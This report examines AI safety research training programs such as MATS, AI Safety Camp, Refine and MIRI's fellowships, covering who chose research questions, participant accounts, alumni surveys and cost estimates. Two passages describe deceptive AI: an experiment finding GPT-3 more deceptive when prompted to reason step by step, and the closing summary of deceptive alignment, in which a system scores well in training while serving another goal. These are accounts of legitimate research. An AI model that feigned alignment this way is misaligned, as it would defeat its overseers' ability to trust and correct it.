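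Mentors still differ in how much freedom they give fellows, as MATS now calls its scholars. In one cybersecurity stream listed in MATS's *Autumn 2026* (2026), the mentors assign the direction and fellows decide how to pursue it. A biosecurity mentor invites fellows to propose ideas the mentor has not considered. In Anthropic's stream, mentors pitch projects and fellows may pitch their own.

The clearest revision is the MATS Residency, which MATS (2026) opened to applications in August. It will support up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months each, close to the length Kidd said connectors needed. One track is only for people founding a new research agenda or organization, not for those joining or extending an existing agenda. According to MATS's *How it works*, a panel of MATS staff and advisers will review the work at regular milestones, so residents will not depend on one mentor's opinion.

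MATS expects the first residents to start in early 2027. The Residency is for experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, so beginners with ideas of their own will first have to build a record elsewhere.

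## What participants and organizers reported afterward

People who later described these programs usually said less about their research question than about other things they gained, such as the confidence to start, a collaborator, or a clear sign that they should do something else. Most accounts are favorable, as one would expect, since most of the writers were still working on AI safety.

### MIRI's fellows and recruits

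CFAR (2017) described three people who had attended the first Summer Fellows Program, in a collection of case studies meant to show its influence on efforts to prevent human extinction. CFAR had run the fellowship and picked the cases, but it also tried to work out what each person would have done otherwise.

Scott Garrabrant had a year of graduate school left and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral job in combinatorics. After the fellowship he committed to MIRI and finished his doctorate in five months. He guessed that without CFAR he would most likely have joined MIRI half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc.

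Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic, had assumed he would need several more years of education before he could contribute. The fellowship convinced him that he did not have to wait for permission, and he went on to help with Garrabrant's research. Eric Bruylant already had ambitious ideas when he arrived, and he gained skills and contacts at the fellowship that helped him pursue some of them. He later joined Arbital, a startup building a website for discussing complex subjects.

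None of the three accounts mentions finding a research question at the fellowship, but CFAR wanted to show the value of its reasoning techniques and may have asked mostly about those.

In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, a participant named Arthur gave a less happy account of AIRCS, a later workshop series run by MIRI and CFAR. He had come explicitly to get a job. On the last night, around a fire, the recruiter told staff and participants how much MIRI's recruiters enjoyed meeting interesting people and how hard such people were to find. Arthur, who still had no answer about the job, found the conversation extremely awkward. He supposed MIRI did not want to reject strangers while they were still in its building. The recruiter replied that the delay was only to confer with coworkers.

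The misunderstanding was small, but it shows a drawback of recruiting through a workshop. Participants who hope for a job have a reason to hide their confusion and to prefer ideas the staff already like, so the workshop is a poor place to try out an unpopular question.

### AI Safety Camp when teams chose their topics

In early 2022 Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher with a doctorate in physics, interviewed a sample of AI Safety Camp participants and mentors. He did not say how many people he interviewed, but all of them came from camps where teams had chosen their own topics. His *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022) gives his estimates, from before and after the interviews, of how much of the camp's value came from each of its functions.

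| What the camp did | Steiner's estimate before | Steiner's estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Let people test whether research suited them | Not listed separately | 35% |
| Let people show their ability to employers and collaborators | 35% | 30% |
| Produced useful research | 25% | 15% |
| Taught people about the field | 15% | Not listed separately |
| Everything else | 25% | 20% |

The percentages are one person's impressions, so their order matters more than the exact figures. Steiner found that participants had typically thought about alignment for one to three years and had useful technical skills but little research experience. He had expected the camp to serve people at many levels, including beginners. Participants cared about their projects but did not aim for the most ambitious work possible in about 100 hours. They wanted to make something they could be proud of, and often valued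 what they learned about themselves more than what they learned about AI. Some decided that alignment research was not for them, which Steiner counted as a success.

Steiner was surprised by how little the mentors had mattered. Unless a mentor "really put in the hours," which most did not, the team made the decisions, and the mentor was like "an occasional shoulder angel" who also proofread the final report. This is weak evidence about SERI MATS, whose scholars could expect to meet their mentors every week. Steiner's interviews are evidence that light supervision has little effect, which is compatible with the MATS organizers' belief that close supervision helps a lot.

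His estimates suggest a drawback to closer supervision. If almost a third of the camp's value came from letting people show what they could do, a mentor who supplied the question and corrected every mistake would reduce that value, because an employer could not tell whose ideas had made the project work. Steiner thought the loss would be greatest in conceptual research, where much of the work is having a good idea. He also pointed out that any short program with a fixed end date favors projects that resemble engineering, because conceptual researchers may flounder for an unpredictable length of time, and a mentor's idea can be just as unpredictable as a participant's.

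In a long reply to Steiner, Remmelt Ellen agreed with the new estimates for the first five camps, but added that the connections people made there had mattered a lot for some careers. He expected later in-person camps to produce more research, and guessed that the estimates for research and testing fit would swap, with research at 35 percent and testing fit at 15 percent. Linda Linsefors found the post much later and said it fit her own view very well. Both organizers therefore accepted that the early camps had produced little research directly, and this concession is more convincing than their praise for the program. Ellen had misunderstood Steiner's request for an interview, so the organizers did not influence Steiner's conclusions before publication.

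The 21 people who filled out AI Safety Camp's feedback form after the 2018 camp in Prague rated their willingness to recommend it at 4.71 out of 5 on average. They gave the ten days of research 4.48, but the preparation weeks only 3.33. Ten said the preparation was not intense enough, and two said it was too intense. One participant described the camp's research as presentable but not publishable.

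Several of the participants' suggestions for the preparation phase did not require an expert. One person wanted small mandatory deliverables, others wanted regular check-ins, and another thought most teams should choose a project manager. A member of a team that had lost momentum said it was unclear who should have got it moving again, but someone else had enjoyed feeling independent rather than managed by the organizers. A team with its own question might therefore get some of what a mentor provides from anyone who sets deadlines and notices when people stop working.

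### The camp in which mentors chose the problems

Steiner had not interviewed anyone from the sixth camp, which was still running when he wrote. He thought mentors would probably pick better topics, but he was not sure this would outweigh any effect on how much mentors and teams cared about the work.

Ellen reported in an early reply that the teams' progress was mixed. About three mentors were a little negative about having mentored a team, and three others were somewhat to very positive. Ellen thought that about two participants would probably continue to work with a mentor individually after the camp.

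The organizers had changed the format partly to serve mentors better, so an even split among mentors is a weak endorsement. But six people's opinions, passed on by an organizer before the camp ended, are not enough to show that the format failed. At least half the teams left their mentor's plan. They may have found a better idea, or found that the original didn't work and had too little help to fix it. Ellen did not say which, or whether the dissatisfied mentors were the ones whose teams had changed plans.

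One participant in the sixth camp was a 61-year-old novelist with a doctorate in symbolic AI, the older approach that builds programs from explicit rules. The novelist joined because a mentor's list of problems included a "non-serious" one, the tabletop role-playing game. By the end, the novelist felt far less knowledgeable about alignment than at the start, and took this as a sure sign of having learned a lot. The novelist was unsure whether a research idea developed with another participant was useful, but planned to use much of what the camp had taught in a novel. The mentor's list attracted someone whom a program looking for promising researchers might not have considered.

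Two years later, when the camp was close to shutting down, Ellen and Linsefors (2024) appealed for money in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, and other alumni gave their opinions in the discussion. Two of them, Marius Hobbhahn and Lucius Bushnaq, had attended the sixth camp and compared it with MATS.

Hobbhahn enjoyed the camp, learned from it, and said it influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety. MATS affected him more, which did not surprise him because it was full-time and in person. He thought the camp's projects were lower in quality than those at MATS, but that its participants were also more junior. He considered the camp most useful to people still finding out whether the work suited them. Steiner had concluded much the same about the earlier camps.

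Bushnaq said MATS could not have replaced the camp for him. He thought there was a good chance he would never have become an alignment researcher without the camp, and the project he had started there was still more or less continuing at Apollo Research. His is one of the few accounts that focus on the research itself, and it comes from the camp where mentors proposed the projects. Bushnaq had also given the camp €5,000, which suggests he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong about what would have happened without it.

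He also took a brief look at the 2024 projects, which research leads had proposed, and was surprised that they seemed no worse on average than the established mentors' projects from his own year. The Long-Term Future Fund's reviewer, by contrast, had thought an earlier camp's leads were markedly worse than those of past years. Both men were mostly judging plans, and neither had followed the projects to the end, so their disagreement leaves open which way of choosing projects is better.

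Some alumni were less enthusiastic. Peter Barnett, who later helped announce MIRI's 2025 fellowship, said the 2021 camp was somewhat useful for getting started, but that his understanding of the problems at the time was "pretty dumb in hindsight." Another former participant learned that policy research was the wrong choice, but that person's research partner found the camp very valuable and became a professional researcher. Linsefors reported that one person from the 2023 camp regretted joining because they could have learned more doing something else.

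Linsefors took that complaint seriously but still thought the camp was clearly worthwhile, because she regularly met alumni who told her how useful it had been. The weakness of this evidence is that an organizer is much more likely to meet alumni who stayed in the field than those who left. Bushnaq's observation that about four of the six people on his team at Apollo had attended a camp has the same weakness, since it also leaves out alumni who left the field.

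### Scholars in the first SERI MATS rounds

One scholar from the 2021 trial remembered it as more open-ended than the later rounds, which had come to resemble apprenticeships. The scholar found the openness helpful but did not know whether the organizers had intended it. The scholar evidently felt free even though a single mentor had drawn up the list of problems.

A scholar from John Wentworth's stream described a very good experience in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* and wrote up the exercises so that others could try them. The workshops taught skills that Wentworth considered useful for alignment research. The scholar guessed that Wentworth stressed some of these skills more than other researchers would, although many were uncontroversial.

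Jay Bailey, an Australian software engineer, wrote a more critical account. His *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant* reports that he had spent five months studying alignment with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund when the program invited him to Berkeley for two months in Owain Evans's stream. His *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* reviews what followed.

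Bailey wanted to get into the program, so he applied to a wide range of mentors who he thought might take him. Evans and Beth Barnes both accepted him, and he chose Evans. Evans had a series of projects for teams of scholars to do under his supervision, but the projects were not ready when the scholars arrived.

While they waited, Bailey and another scholar pursued a question of their own, whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, became better at deception when prompted to reason step by step. It did, and they wrote up the result within a day or two. Bailey found the speed extremely exciting. But Evans asked them not to publish because he feared the finding could help people make AI more capable. Bailey disagreed about the danger but accepted the decision. About a year later, he felt free to discuss the idea because Apollo Research had produced an improved version to demonstrate at the British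 government's AI Safety Summit.

Evans was supervising the scholars and had a safety reason for his request. Still, the episode shows that a mentor's authority could extend to a question the scholars had thought of themselves, at a time when they had no assigned project. Bailey said the episode had curbed his sense of agency, and he became reluctant to push ahead independently. He blamed himself for not being more resilient, since the experiment might just as easily have found nothing.

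He did not get much done in the remaining time. He spent part of it trying to improve his mathematics instead of using his strength in engineering. He was also not very excited about the work, because he had applied so widely. He still recommended SERI MATS to people who already had a clear idea of what they wanted to do in alignment.

That recommendation complicates one argument for mentor-led programs, which is that assigned problems help people who do not yet know what to work on. Bailey thought his own lack of direction was a large part of why he got so little from the program. A mentor could not make him care about an assigned problem. His experience also suggests that choosing a mentor can require almost as much knowledge of the field as choosing a research question.

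Bailey applied again, this time only to Neel Nanda, and joined a two-week research sprint with a teammate who already had a project idea. Bailey struggled to keep up, and after a week the teammate suggested they continue separately. Bailey did not know what to do alone and gave up within days. In retrospect, he called the split the best thing that could have happened, because it showed him that this kind of research did not suit him before he spent two more months on it. The British government's AI task force later hired him, and he expected to make better use of his engineering skills there.

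MATS presents a much more favorable account on its own website. In the testimonial *Jay Bailey*, Bailey calls the program "an excellent environment to get productive work done" and says that he made connections and learned a great deal about his mentor's subject. His longer account confirms that the connections were valuable, since he met his next collaborator through the program. His praise for the program's productivity is much harder to reconcile with his later statement that he "didn't get a lot done." The testimonial does not mention the late projects or the unpublished experiment.

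Bailey said he wrote the longer account partly so that people whose plans had gone wrong could see that his had too. He noted that readers mostly see the field's impressive results and mistake them for its average output. His story still ended fairly happily, though he had planned to leave the field if he failed to get a job and two funders turned him down.

### Refine and the search for new agendas

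Adam Shimi helped AI Safety Camp switch to mentor-proposed problems. Almost immediately afterward, in 2022, he took the opposite approach by starting Refine, an incubator for people who wanted to develop their own conceptual approaches to alignment. Conjecture hosted it, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it.

Shimi argued in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that no existing approach seemed likely to solve the problem, so the field needed many more people trying very different ones. He thought mentor-led programs made this harder, because a beginner who learns the subject from one researcher also absorbs that person's assumptions about the problem and may then be unable to see it any other way. He called SERI MATS an "accelerated PhD" and said the same of the camp he had just worked on. But people who started alone got almost no feedback, and many wrongly believed they first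 had to master mathematics, philosophy and everything already written on alignment.

Shimi's solution was a generalist mentor, someone who could find merits and faults in almost any approach without promoting one of their own. He was the only such mentor. He chose five participants for a three-month program from August to October 2022 and gave them a stipend, travel and housing. They were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman.

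Not all five were newcomers. Linsefors had started AI Safety Camp, and Gietelink Oldenziel had written a post at MIRI's 2018 writing day, according to Pace's list. By Shimi's count, two had been deeply involved with the field, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was relatively new.

Before the program, they read posts by Andrew Critch, Wentworth, Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, four of whom became SERI MATS mentors that winter. Refine's participants therefore encountered several established views, but without having to work for the people who held them. They spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what kinds of evidence could support a claim about alignment. For the next ten weeks, they repeated a cycle:

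- A participant came up with an idea and explored it.
- Shimi and the participant discussed its assumptions, its limits and what was interesting about it even if it was wrong.
- If they saw no good way to take it further, the participant wrote it up and started on another.
- If the discussion raised promising new directions, the participant pursued those.

Shimi worried that constant judgment would discourage people from taking risks. He therefore planned to evaluate participants during selection and after the program, but to concentrate on helping them in between. Five established researchers, including Hubinger and Wentworth, agreed to read work by at least some of the participants and say whether it excited them.

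Alignment Forum's *Refine* lists posts connected with the program, including some from three "blog post days" similar to MIRI's writing days. Bricman wrote about tying an AI's internal representations to human ones, Chin asked what would happen if researchers treated AI safety as an ordinary safety engineering problem, and Gietelink Oldenziel contributed *All the posts I will never write*.

Shimi had wanted Refine to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), published a few weeks after the program ended, he reported that none of the five participants had met that goal. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt they needed to learn more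 before working directly on alignment.

The participants were much happier than this score suggests. They had published about 25 posts, and several outside researchers told Shimi that the participants now understood the alignment problem deeply, although he also received negative comments. In the exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Refine got perfect recommendations despite failing at its main research goal, so the high scores from Prague and Bailey's testimonial should count for little as evidence about research.

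Shimi blamed himself for much of the result. He had advertised mainly on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so the applicants were too alike, and he could not have found a linguist or a sociologist. Every participant also needed to improve in at least one trait he considered essential, such as generating original ideas or coping with the strain of independent research. He had spent too much time on his own theories and on comments about individual ideas. He now thought participants should first have surveyed the latest research, looked for as many flaws as possible in existing accounts of alignment, and worked out how their research was supposed to help.

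Shimi's proposed changes would have moved Refine closer to MIRI's practice of teaching the subject before asking for ideas. He had feared that beginners would absorb their mentors' assumptions, but he also spent much of his time translating participants' ideas into a form relevant to alignment. A better grounding in the subject would have saved some of that effort. Participants could have gained it from a survey of competing views instead of from one mentor, which might have protected them from the influence he feared.

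Refine is weak evidence against asking newcomers for original questions. Even if each participant had a 20 percent chance of finding a radically new agenda, a group of five would find none about a third of the time. At 10 percent, still impressive for three months' work, that chance would be 59 percent. Shimi also scored the program almost as soon as it ended. The result does rule out the most optimistic hope, that an able newcomer with time and a sympathetic critic would usually produce a new agenda within a few months.

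By then Shimi had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it left the hardest question, what needed to be done to solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought that might be sensible if there were plenty of time or if he had no ideas of his own, but his team at Conjecture was already working on the question. He also thought he was worse at running programs than most of the people he knew who ran them. He planned no second cohort and left the training of conceptual researchers largely to SERI MATS, whose reliance on mentors had helped persuade him to start Refine.

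## Surveys, career tracking and cost

Tracking participants' careers after a program tests its results better than asking whether they would recommend it. The most detailed attempt for any of these programs covers AI Safety Camp. In January 2024 Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the camp's participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. They put the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

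Holton and Yagudin modelled a field's output as the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, their productivity and how well their projects suit them. Only the number of researchers can grow without limit, and a short camp probably cannot change the other three factors for long. Arb therefore counted new researchers without judging the quality of their work. It also assumed that more safety research is good, that the camp does no harm, and that established researchers gain nothing from attending.

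### Eight people out of 101

Arb looked up the careers of 101 people from camps 4 to 6, which were all online and far enough in the past for later work to have appeared. It found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one piece afterward, not counting the camp project or anything that grew out of it. Arb then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9 percent of the 101, who had plausibly changed course toward AI safety.

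Nearly half of the 101 alumni had published on AI or AI safety. Most of them had either published before the camp or published only work that came from it. Counting all published alumni would have given a figure about six times as high as Arb's.

The count of eight could still be too high or too low. It excludes anyone whose only later papers continued a camp project, although the camp may have helped such a person the most, and anyone who went into policy and published nothing. But the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have entered the field without it. Arb had no comparison group, such as applicants whom the camp narrowly rejected. Given chance variation, eight out of 101 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent.

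Arb also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of about 249 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Four of 24 is a conversion rate of 17 percent, but the rate falls to 1.6 percent if none of the people who did not reply were converted. Arb considered the tracking figure the most reasonable of its estimates. Holton, who carried out the investigation, had expected virtually everyone to be headed for the field already, and the number of clear exceptions surprised him.

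The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment and paid $10,000 for it. Arb disclosed that its directors were camp alumni and that both they and the organizers had commented on a draft. One director, Gavin Leech, is presented in the report as a typical researcher produced by the camp. He was also among the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, a group small enough that his answer noticeably affects the result. Linsefors replied to critics that the organizers had wanted to test their own beliefs and were unlikely to hire Arb again, so Arb had little reason to flatter them. Ellen conceded that paid evaluators rarely criticize their clients and advised reading the report with some skepticism. The tracking results are less vulnerable to this conflict of interest because they start from public records, although Arb used its own judgment to narrow 21 people to eight.

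Critics also objected that a head count is the wrong measure if a few people do most of the valuable research. Suppose only one in eight of the new researchers did important work. Each important researcher would then cost eight times as much as a new one, and the camp's value would depend on whether that one person needed it. Linsefors agreed that this was important. She said she had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni for a second report, but the camp's fundraising appeal a year later mentioned no results from those interviews.

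### What a new researcher costs

Arb estimated the camp's cost per new researcher by dividing its yearly budget by the number of new researchers it expected. It assumed a budget between $60,000 and $300,000 and 100 participants a year, of whom 5 to 10 percent would become researchers. The lowest estimate is $6,000 ($60,000 divided by 10 new researchers) and the highest is $60,000 ($300,000 divided by five). The other two combinations give the $12,000 and $30,000 in Arb's summary.

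The table applies the same division to the other conversion rates that Arb considered.

| Share of participants who become new researchers | Cost each with a $60,000 budget | Cost each with a $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (four survey respondents and nobody else) | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% (the eight people tracked) | $8,000 | $38,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
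| 20.8% (everyone with a first publication afterward) | $3,000 | $14,000 |

Within Arb's range, the budget matters more than the conversion rate because the budget varies by a factor of five and the rate by a factor of two. The two budgets match plans that AI Safety Camp published in a funding appeal. The $58,000 plan paid two organizers for four months and offered participants no stipends. The $313,000 plan paid three organizers for six months and set aside $185,000 for stipends, which account for nearly three-quarters of the difference between the plans.

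Arb assumed the same conversion rates for both plans, which is doubtful because under the cheaper plan the organizers would have started the projects and then given the teams no continuous support. If stipends and support help people stay in the field, the $6,000 estimate is too optimistic; otherwise, the camp should not pay for them.

The assumption of 100 participants is probably too low for recent camps. The ninth had 159 participants and two staff members, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. At that size, a $60,000 camp would cost about $3,800 to $7,500 per new researcher, if participants became researchers at the same rate as in a smaller camp. But the budgets leave out a good deal of unpaid work. Ellen and Linsefors began the ninth camp as volunteers, and neither budget counts the hours participants spent without a stipend.

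Arb calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund spent about $80,000 to support a researcher for a year, and suggested that creating a new researcher for about $40,000 compared well. Kidd, commenting for MATS, called this a false equivalence because a new researcher's work still has to be funded. Whether Arb's comparison holds depends partly on who pays for that work. If a university or company hires the new researcher, the original donor gets the later research at no extra cost.

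Another commenter asked how the camp compared with programs that the Center for AI Safety had assessed in "quality-adjusted research years." Arb first assumed that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would do ten such years of work, or 333 years per $1 million. The commenter pointed out that the center discounted future research by 20 percent a year, which reduces ten years to about 4.5. Arb applied the discount, excluded the half of alumni it guessed would become engineers, and got about 75 years. It added that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve the figure again. Together, these changes would lower the estimate by almost nine-tenths, and none of them came from new data about the camp.

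### Results from individual camps

Arb tracked three camps and published only their combined result. When a reader objected to lumping the camps together, Arb replied that these three were recent, online and more consistent in format. But the three differed in who chose the research question, because participants began working on mentors' problems with the sixth camp.

Separate figures for each camp would not have settled much. If a third of the 101 people had attended the sixth camp and four of the eight new researchers had come from it, its conversion rate would have been about 12 percent, twice that of the other two camps combined. Even if the format made no difference, a rate at least that high would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The fourth camp would also be an unfair test of participants' questions because the organizers had to move it online suddenly when the pandemic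 began. Ellen has called the third and fourth camps the lowest in quality and said he was burned out during the third.

In a later appeal, AI Safety Camp gave a partial list, by camp, of grants to projects that had started at its first nine camps. The listed grants total about $1.4 million, and the table groups them by who chose the research questions.

| Camps | Who chose the questions | Grants listed | Share going to the largest project |
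|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Participants | $324,000 | $240,000 |
| 6 | Mentors | $135,000 | $125,000 |
| 7 | People with some experience guiding research | $305,000 | $305,000 |
| 8 and 9 | Research leads | $614,000 | $594,000 |

These totals are a poor measure of the formats. Three projects received more than four-fifths of the money: one on modeling cooperation, one on policy for high-risk AI, and one on whether artificial general intelligence can be made safe at all. The last is led by Ellen, the camp's organizer. Later camps were also larger, and the list is incomplete. Lucius Bushnaq, who attended the sixth camp, said his project received more grants after the $125,000 one. Still, the figures are consistent with the critics' view that a few projects matter far more than the rest, and they don't show that projects did worse when someone other than an established mentor proposed them.

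Most respondents to the feedback form from the second camp, in Prague, loved the participant-led program. When asked whether they would recommend the camp, 16 of the 21 gave the top score, and nobody gave less than 3. Their responses don't establish that they loved the camp because they had chosen the topics, especially since they rated topic generation low.

### MATS's alumni surveys

In September 2024, MATS reported on a survey of alumni from its first four cohorts, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people replied, 46 percent of those alumni. Of the respondents, 49 percent had jobs or internships in alignment or in controlling AI systems, and another 29 percent did alignment research independently. MATS leads its summary with the combined figure of 78 percent.

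The true share could be anywhere from about 36 percent, if none of the alumni who did not reply worked on alignment, to about 90 percent, if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey alone is not enough to estimate it more precisely. MATS also combined the four rounds, so readers cannot tell whether scholars from the trial with one mentor fared differently from those who chose among many.

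The survey included questions about what difference MATS had made, which is closer to what Arb wanted to know. Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research during or after the program, most often as a post on the discussion site LessWrong. MATS reported that 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Combining "possibly" with the much stronger answer "probably" may overstate the effect. Ten percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

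Eighty-two percent of alumni said their peers had been the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 72 percent said the same of mentorship. The less useful mentors were generally those with little time or little experience. These results support both the organizers' belief that close supervision helps and AI Safety Camp's original bet that newcomers could learn a lot from each other.

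A few respondents described drawbacks. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their previous job. Another left feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community and became less involved, though they did not blame only MATS.

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the results, warns that the respondents are disproportionately engaged and successful, and that the survey is best read as an upper bound on the program's effect. Its breakdown by cohort starts with the summer of 2023, so it leaves out the first three rounds, and each group has only 4 to 20 people.

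Some of the analysis is hard to trust. For one cohort, it lists all 18 respondents at companies building the most advanced AI and 94 percent of them at AI safety organizations, so either the categories overlap almost completely or the data contain an error. The written summary also emphasizes connections and credentials over skills, but respondents named better skills most often as a benefit (32 times), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Together, though, the last three received more than twice as many mentions as skills. A mentor-led program can therefore help someone's career considerably without making them much better at research.

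### Size, cost and selection

MATS is now much larger than it was in 2022. It reported 63 scholars and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24. By 2026 a typical cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS was moving from two cohorts a year to three. MATS said its total since late 2021 had passed 500 researchers by early 2026.

In an appeal for money for MATS's 2026 programs, Kidd wrote that 80 percent of pre-2025 alumni worked on AI safety and that 10 percent had founded an organization or team in the field. By November 2026, MATS was reporting that 75 percent of pre-2026 alumni worked in AI alignment, transparency and security. The newer figure includes people who had only just finished, so the small drop does not necessarily mean that the program had become less effective. MATS published both figures without explaining how it had calculated them. It had said in 2024 that it was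 looking up each alumnus's job independently, which would avoid the bias of a voluntary survey.

Kidd also put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, though it has probably risen since. MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing in summer 2026. For the 12-week program starting in January 2027, it offers a $19,200 stipend and at least $24,000 for computing. If other costs stayed the same and fellows spent all their computing money, each additional fellow would now cost about $57,000.

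Arb's two budgets for AI Safety Camp come to $600 to $3,000 per participant, so even at Kidd's lower figure a MATS fellow costs 14 to 68 times as much. Much of the gap is due to the longer hours at MATS. A fellow working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks works 480 hours, compared with about 120 for a camp participant who does the minimum of ten hours a week. Per hour, MATS costs 3 to 17 times as much, and it also provides housing, meals and computing.

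Even if none of the MATS fellows would have entered the field otherwise, the program would cost $40,800 per new researcher, more than Arb's central range for the camp. Kidd replied that MATS mainly speeds up the careers of people who might have become researchers anyway. Arb calculated that an independent researcher costs $80,000 a year, so $40,800 would fund about six months of research. By that rough standard, MATS would pay for itself if it brought fellows' careers forward by an average of six months, before counting any improvement in quality or the mentors' time. The surveys do not measure how far MATS brought careers forward on average.

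Comparing programs by the proportion of their alumni who work in the field is unfair, because the programs select different people. Suppose 60 percent of one program's participants would have become researchers anyway, compared with 10 percent of another's. If each program raises that proportion by ten percentage points, 70 percent of the first program's alumni will work in the field and 20 percent of the second's. The first will look three and a half times as successful, even though both programs had the same effect.

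The first AI Safety Camp accepted nearly four-fifths of its applicants, while MATS made offers to about 5 percent of its applicants for the summer of 2026. Their participants also overlap. One alumnus said they started in alignment at AI Safety Camp, attended two rounds of MATS and then received a grant for independent research. Both programs can truthfully count that person as a success, so adding their totals would count the same career twice.

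Even the satisfaction scores for MATS and the Prague camp are nearly identical, despite the programs' very different formats. Kidd wrote that participants rated a recent MATS cohort 9.4 out of 10, and the Prague camp averaged 4.71 out of 5 on whether participants would recommend it.

### Funders' judgments

Oliver Habryka, the Long-Term Future Fund reviewer who had found little to like in a later camp's projects, thought the camp's past results were no longer a good guide to its future. He felt good about the fund's grants to earlier camps but expected those after 2021 to be substantially worse. For a camp in 2023, he looked directly at the proposed research leads and their teams, and gave the leads' quality more weight than he would have before because the format now depended so heavily on them. He considered paying only for the projects he liked, but there were too few.

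Habryka's reasoning is a serious objection to Arb's cost estimate. Holton's forecast of 5 to 10 percent assumed that the camp would continue as it was, but the figure came from camps without research leads, and the camp had changed by the time Arb published it. But Habryka was judging only plans. The project on policy for high-risk AI, which later received more grant money than any other on the camp's list, came from the eighth camp, in 2023. That does not prove him wrong about the average project, and it may have been one of the few he liked.

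Linsefors was not surprised that one evaluator disliked most of the camp's projects, because the camp accepted such a broad range. She expected other evaluators to disagree about which projects were good. She also pointed out that funding for AI safety as a whole had fallen sharply at the same time as he changed his mind.

One evaluator's opinion could matter a great deal because, according to the camp's funding appeal, the same person had assessed it for both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another major donor. The lack of support from Open Philanthropy is weaker evidence of the camp's quality. Ellen said the camp did not fit Open Philanthropy's programs and had sent it only a brief application, in 2023, to replace money from FTX. He also suspected that his public criticism of the funder's support for AI companies had not helped. MATS, by contrast, still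 receives most of its support from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

The Long-Term Future Fund is now closing. Its managers want to do other work and have found some unusual grants legally difficult to make, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. They also noted that many more grantmakers support AI safety now than when the fund began in 2017. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* dates the new fund to August 2026. It will accept applications at any time and make small grants to individuals, including people with early projects and no introduction to a funder.

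## Who posed the research questions, and who became a mentor

The two best-documented papers from these programs both began with newcomers, one at MIRI's 2018 fellowship and the other at the fifth AI Safety Camp. The newcomers chose both projects themselves, but picked problems that established researchers had already been discussing. They added a clearer account of the problem in the first paper and an experiment in the second.

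### Learned optimization

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what could go wrong if training produced a system with its own goal. A learning algorithm adjusts a neural network until the network scores well on some measure. The finished network may just follow rules of thumb, or it may search through possible plans for the ones that best serve an internal goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind of network a mesa-optimizer.

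Training only ensures that the internal goal leads to good scores during training. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might still go to the doors, or it might go to whatever is red. *Risks from Learned Optimization* called matching the internal goal to the training measure "inner alignment," and choosing a measure that reflects what people want "outer alignment." A particular concern in the paper was deceptive alignment, in which a system understands what its trainers are measuring and scores well as a means to some other end.

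In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, Hubinger described how the paper came about. He met MIRI staff at an effective altruism conference, and they invited him to a programming internship. During the internship he went to the summer fellowship, where people were talking about "optimization daemons," an earlier name for the problem the paper addresses. He and several other attendees decided to study it.

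Hubinger claims somewhat more in his résumé, saying that he came up with the idea for the paper and organized the research group. Both accounts can be true if his idea was to write a paper about a problem that others had raised. He dates the internship to the summer of 2017, but also lists work at Google in the same four months. The internship was almost certainly in 2018, when MIRI listed him among its participants at a July workshop. MIRI (2018) reported that its six interns that summer all attended the fellowship, which had received more than 170 applications for 30 places.

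Pace's list of posts from that year's writing day includes four of the paper's five authors. Hubinger wrote about type theory, the subject of his internship, rather than the problem he later became known for. Garrabrant, the fifth author, was on MIRI's staff, but *Risks from Learned Optimization*, in the version serialized online, credits the other four with equal contributions and does not name a supervisor. The paper thanks 13 people for comments, including Christiano, Demski, Armstrong and Linsefors.

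The paper came out on June 11, 2019, 11 months after the 18-day fellowship that brought its authors together and gave them a subject. The fellowship was far too short for them to do the work. MIRI paid for the research, which helped the group continue without a formal program.

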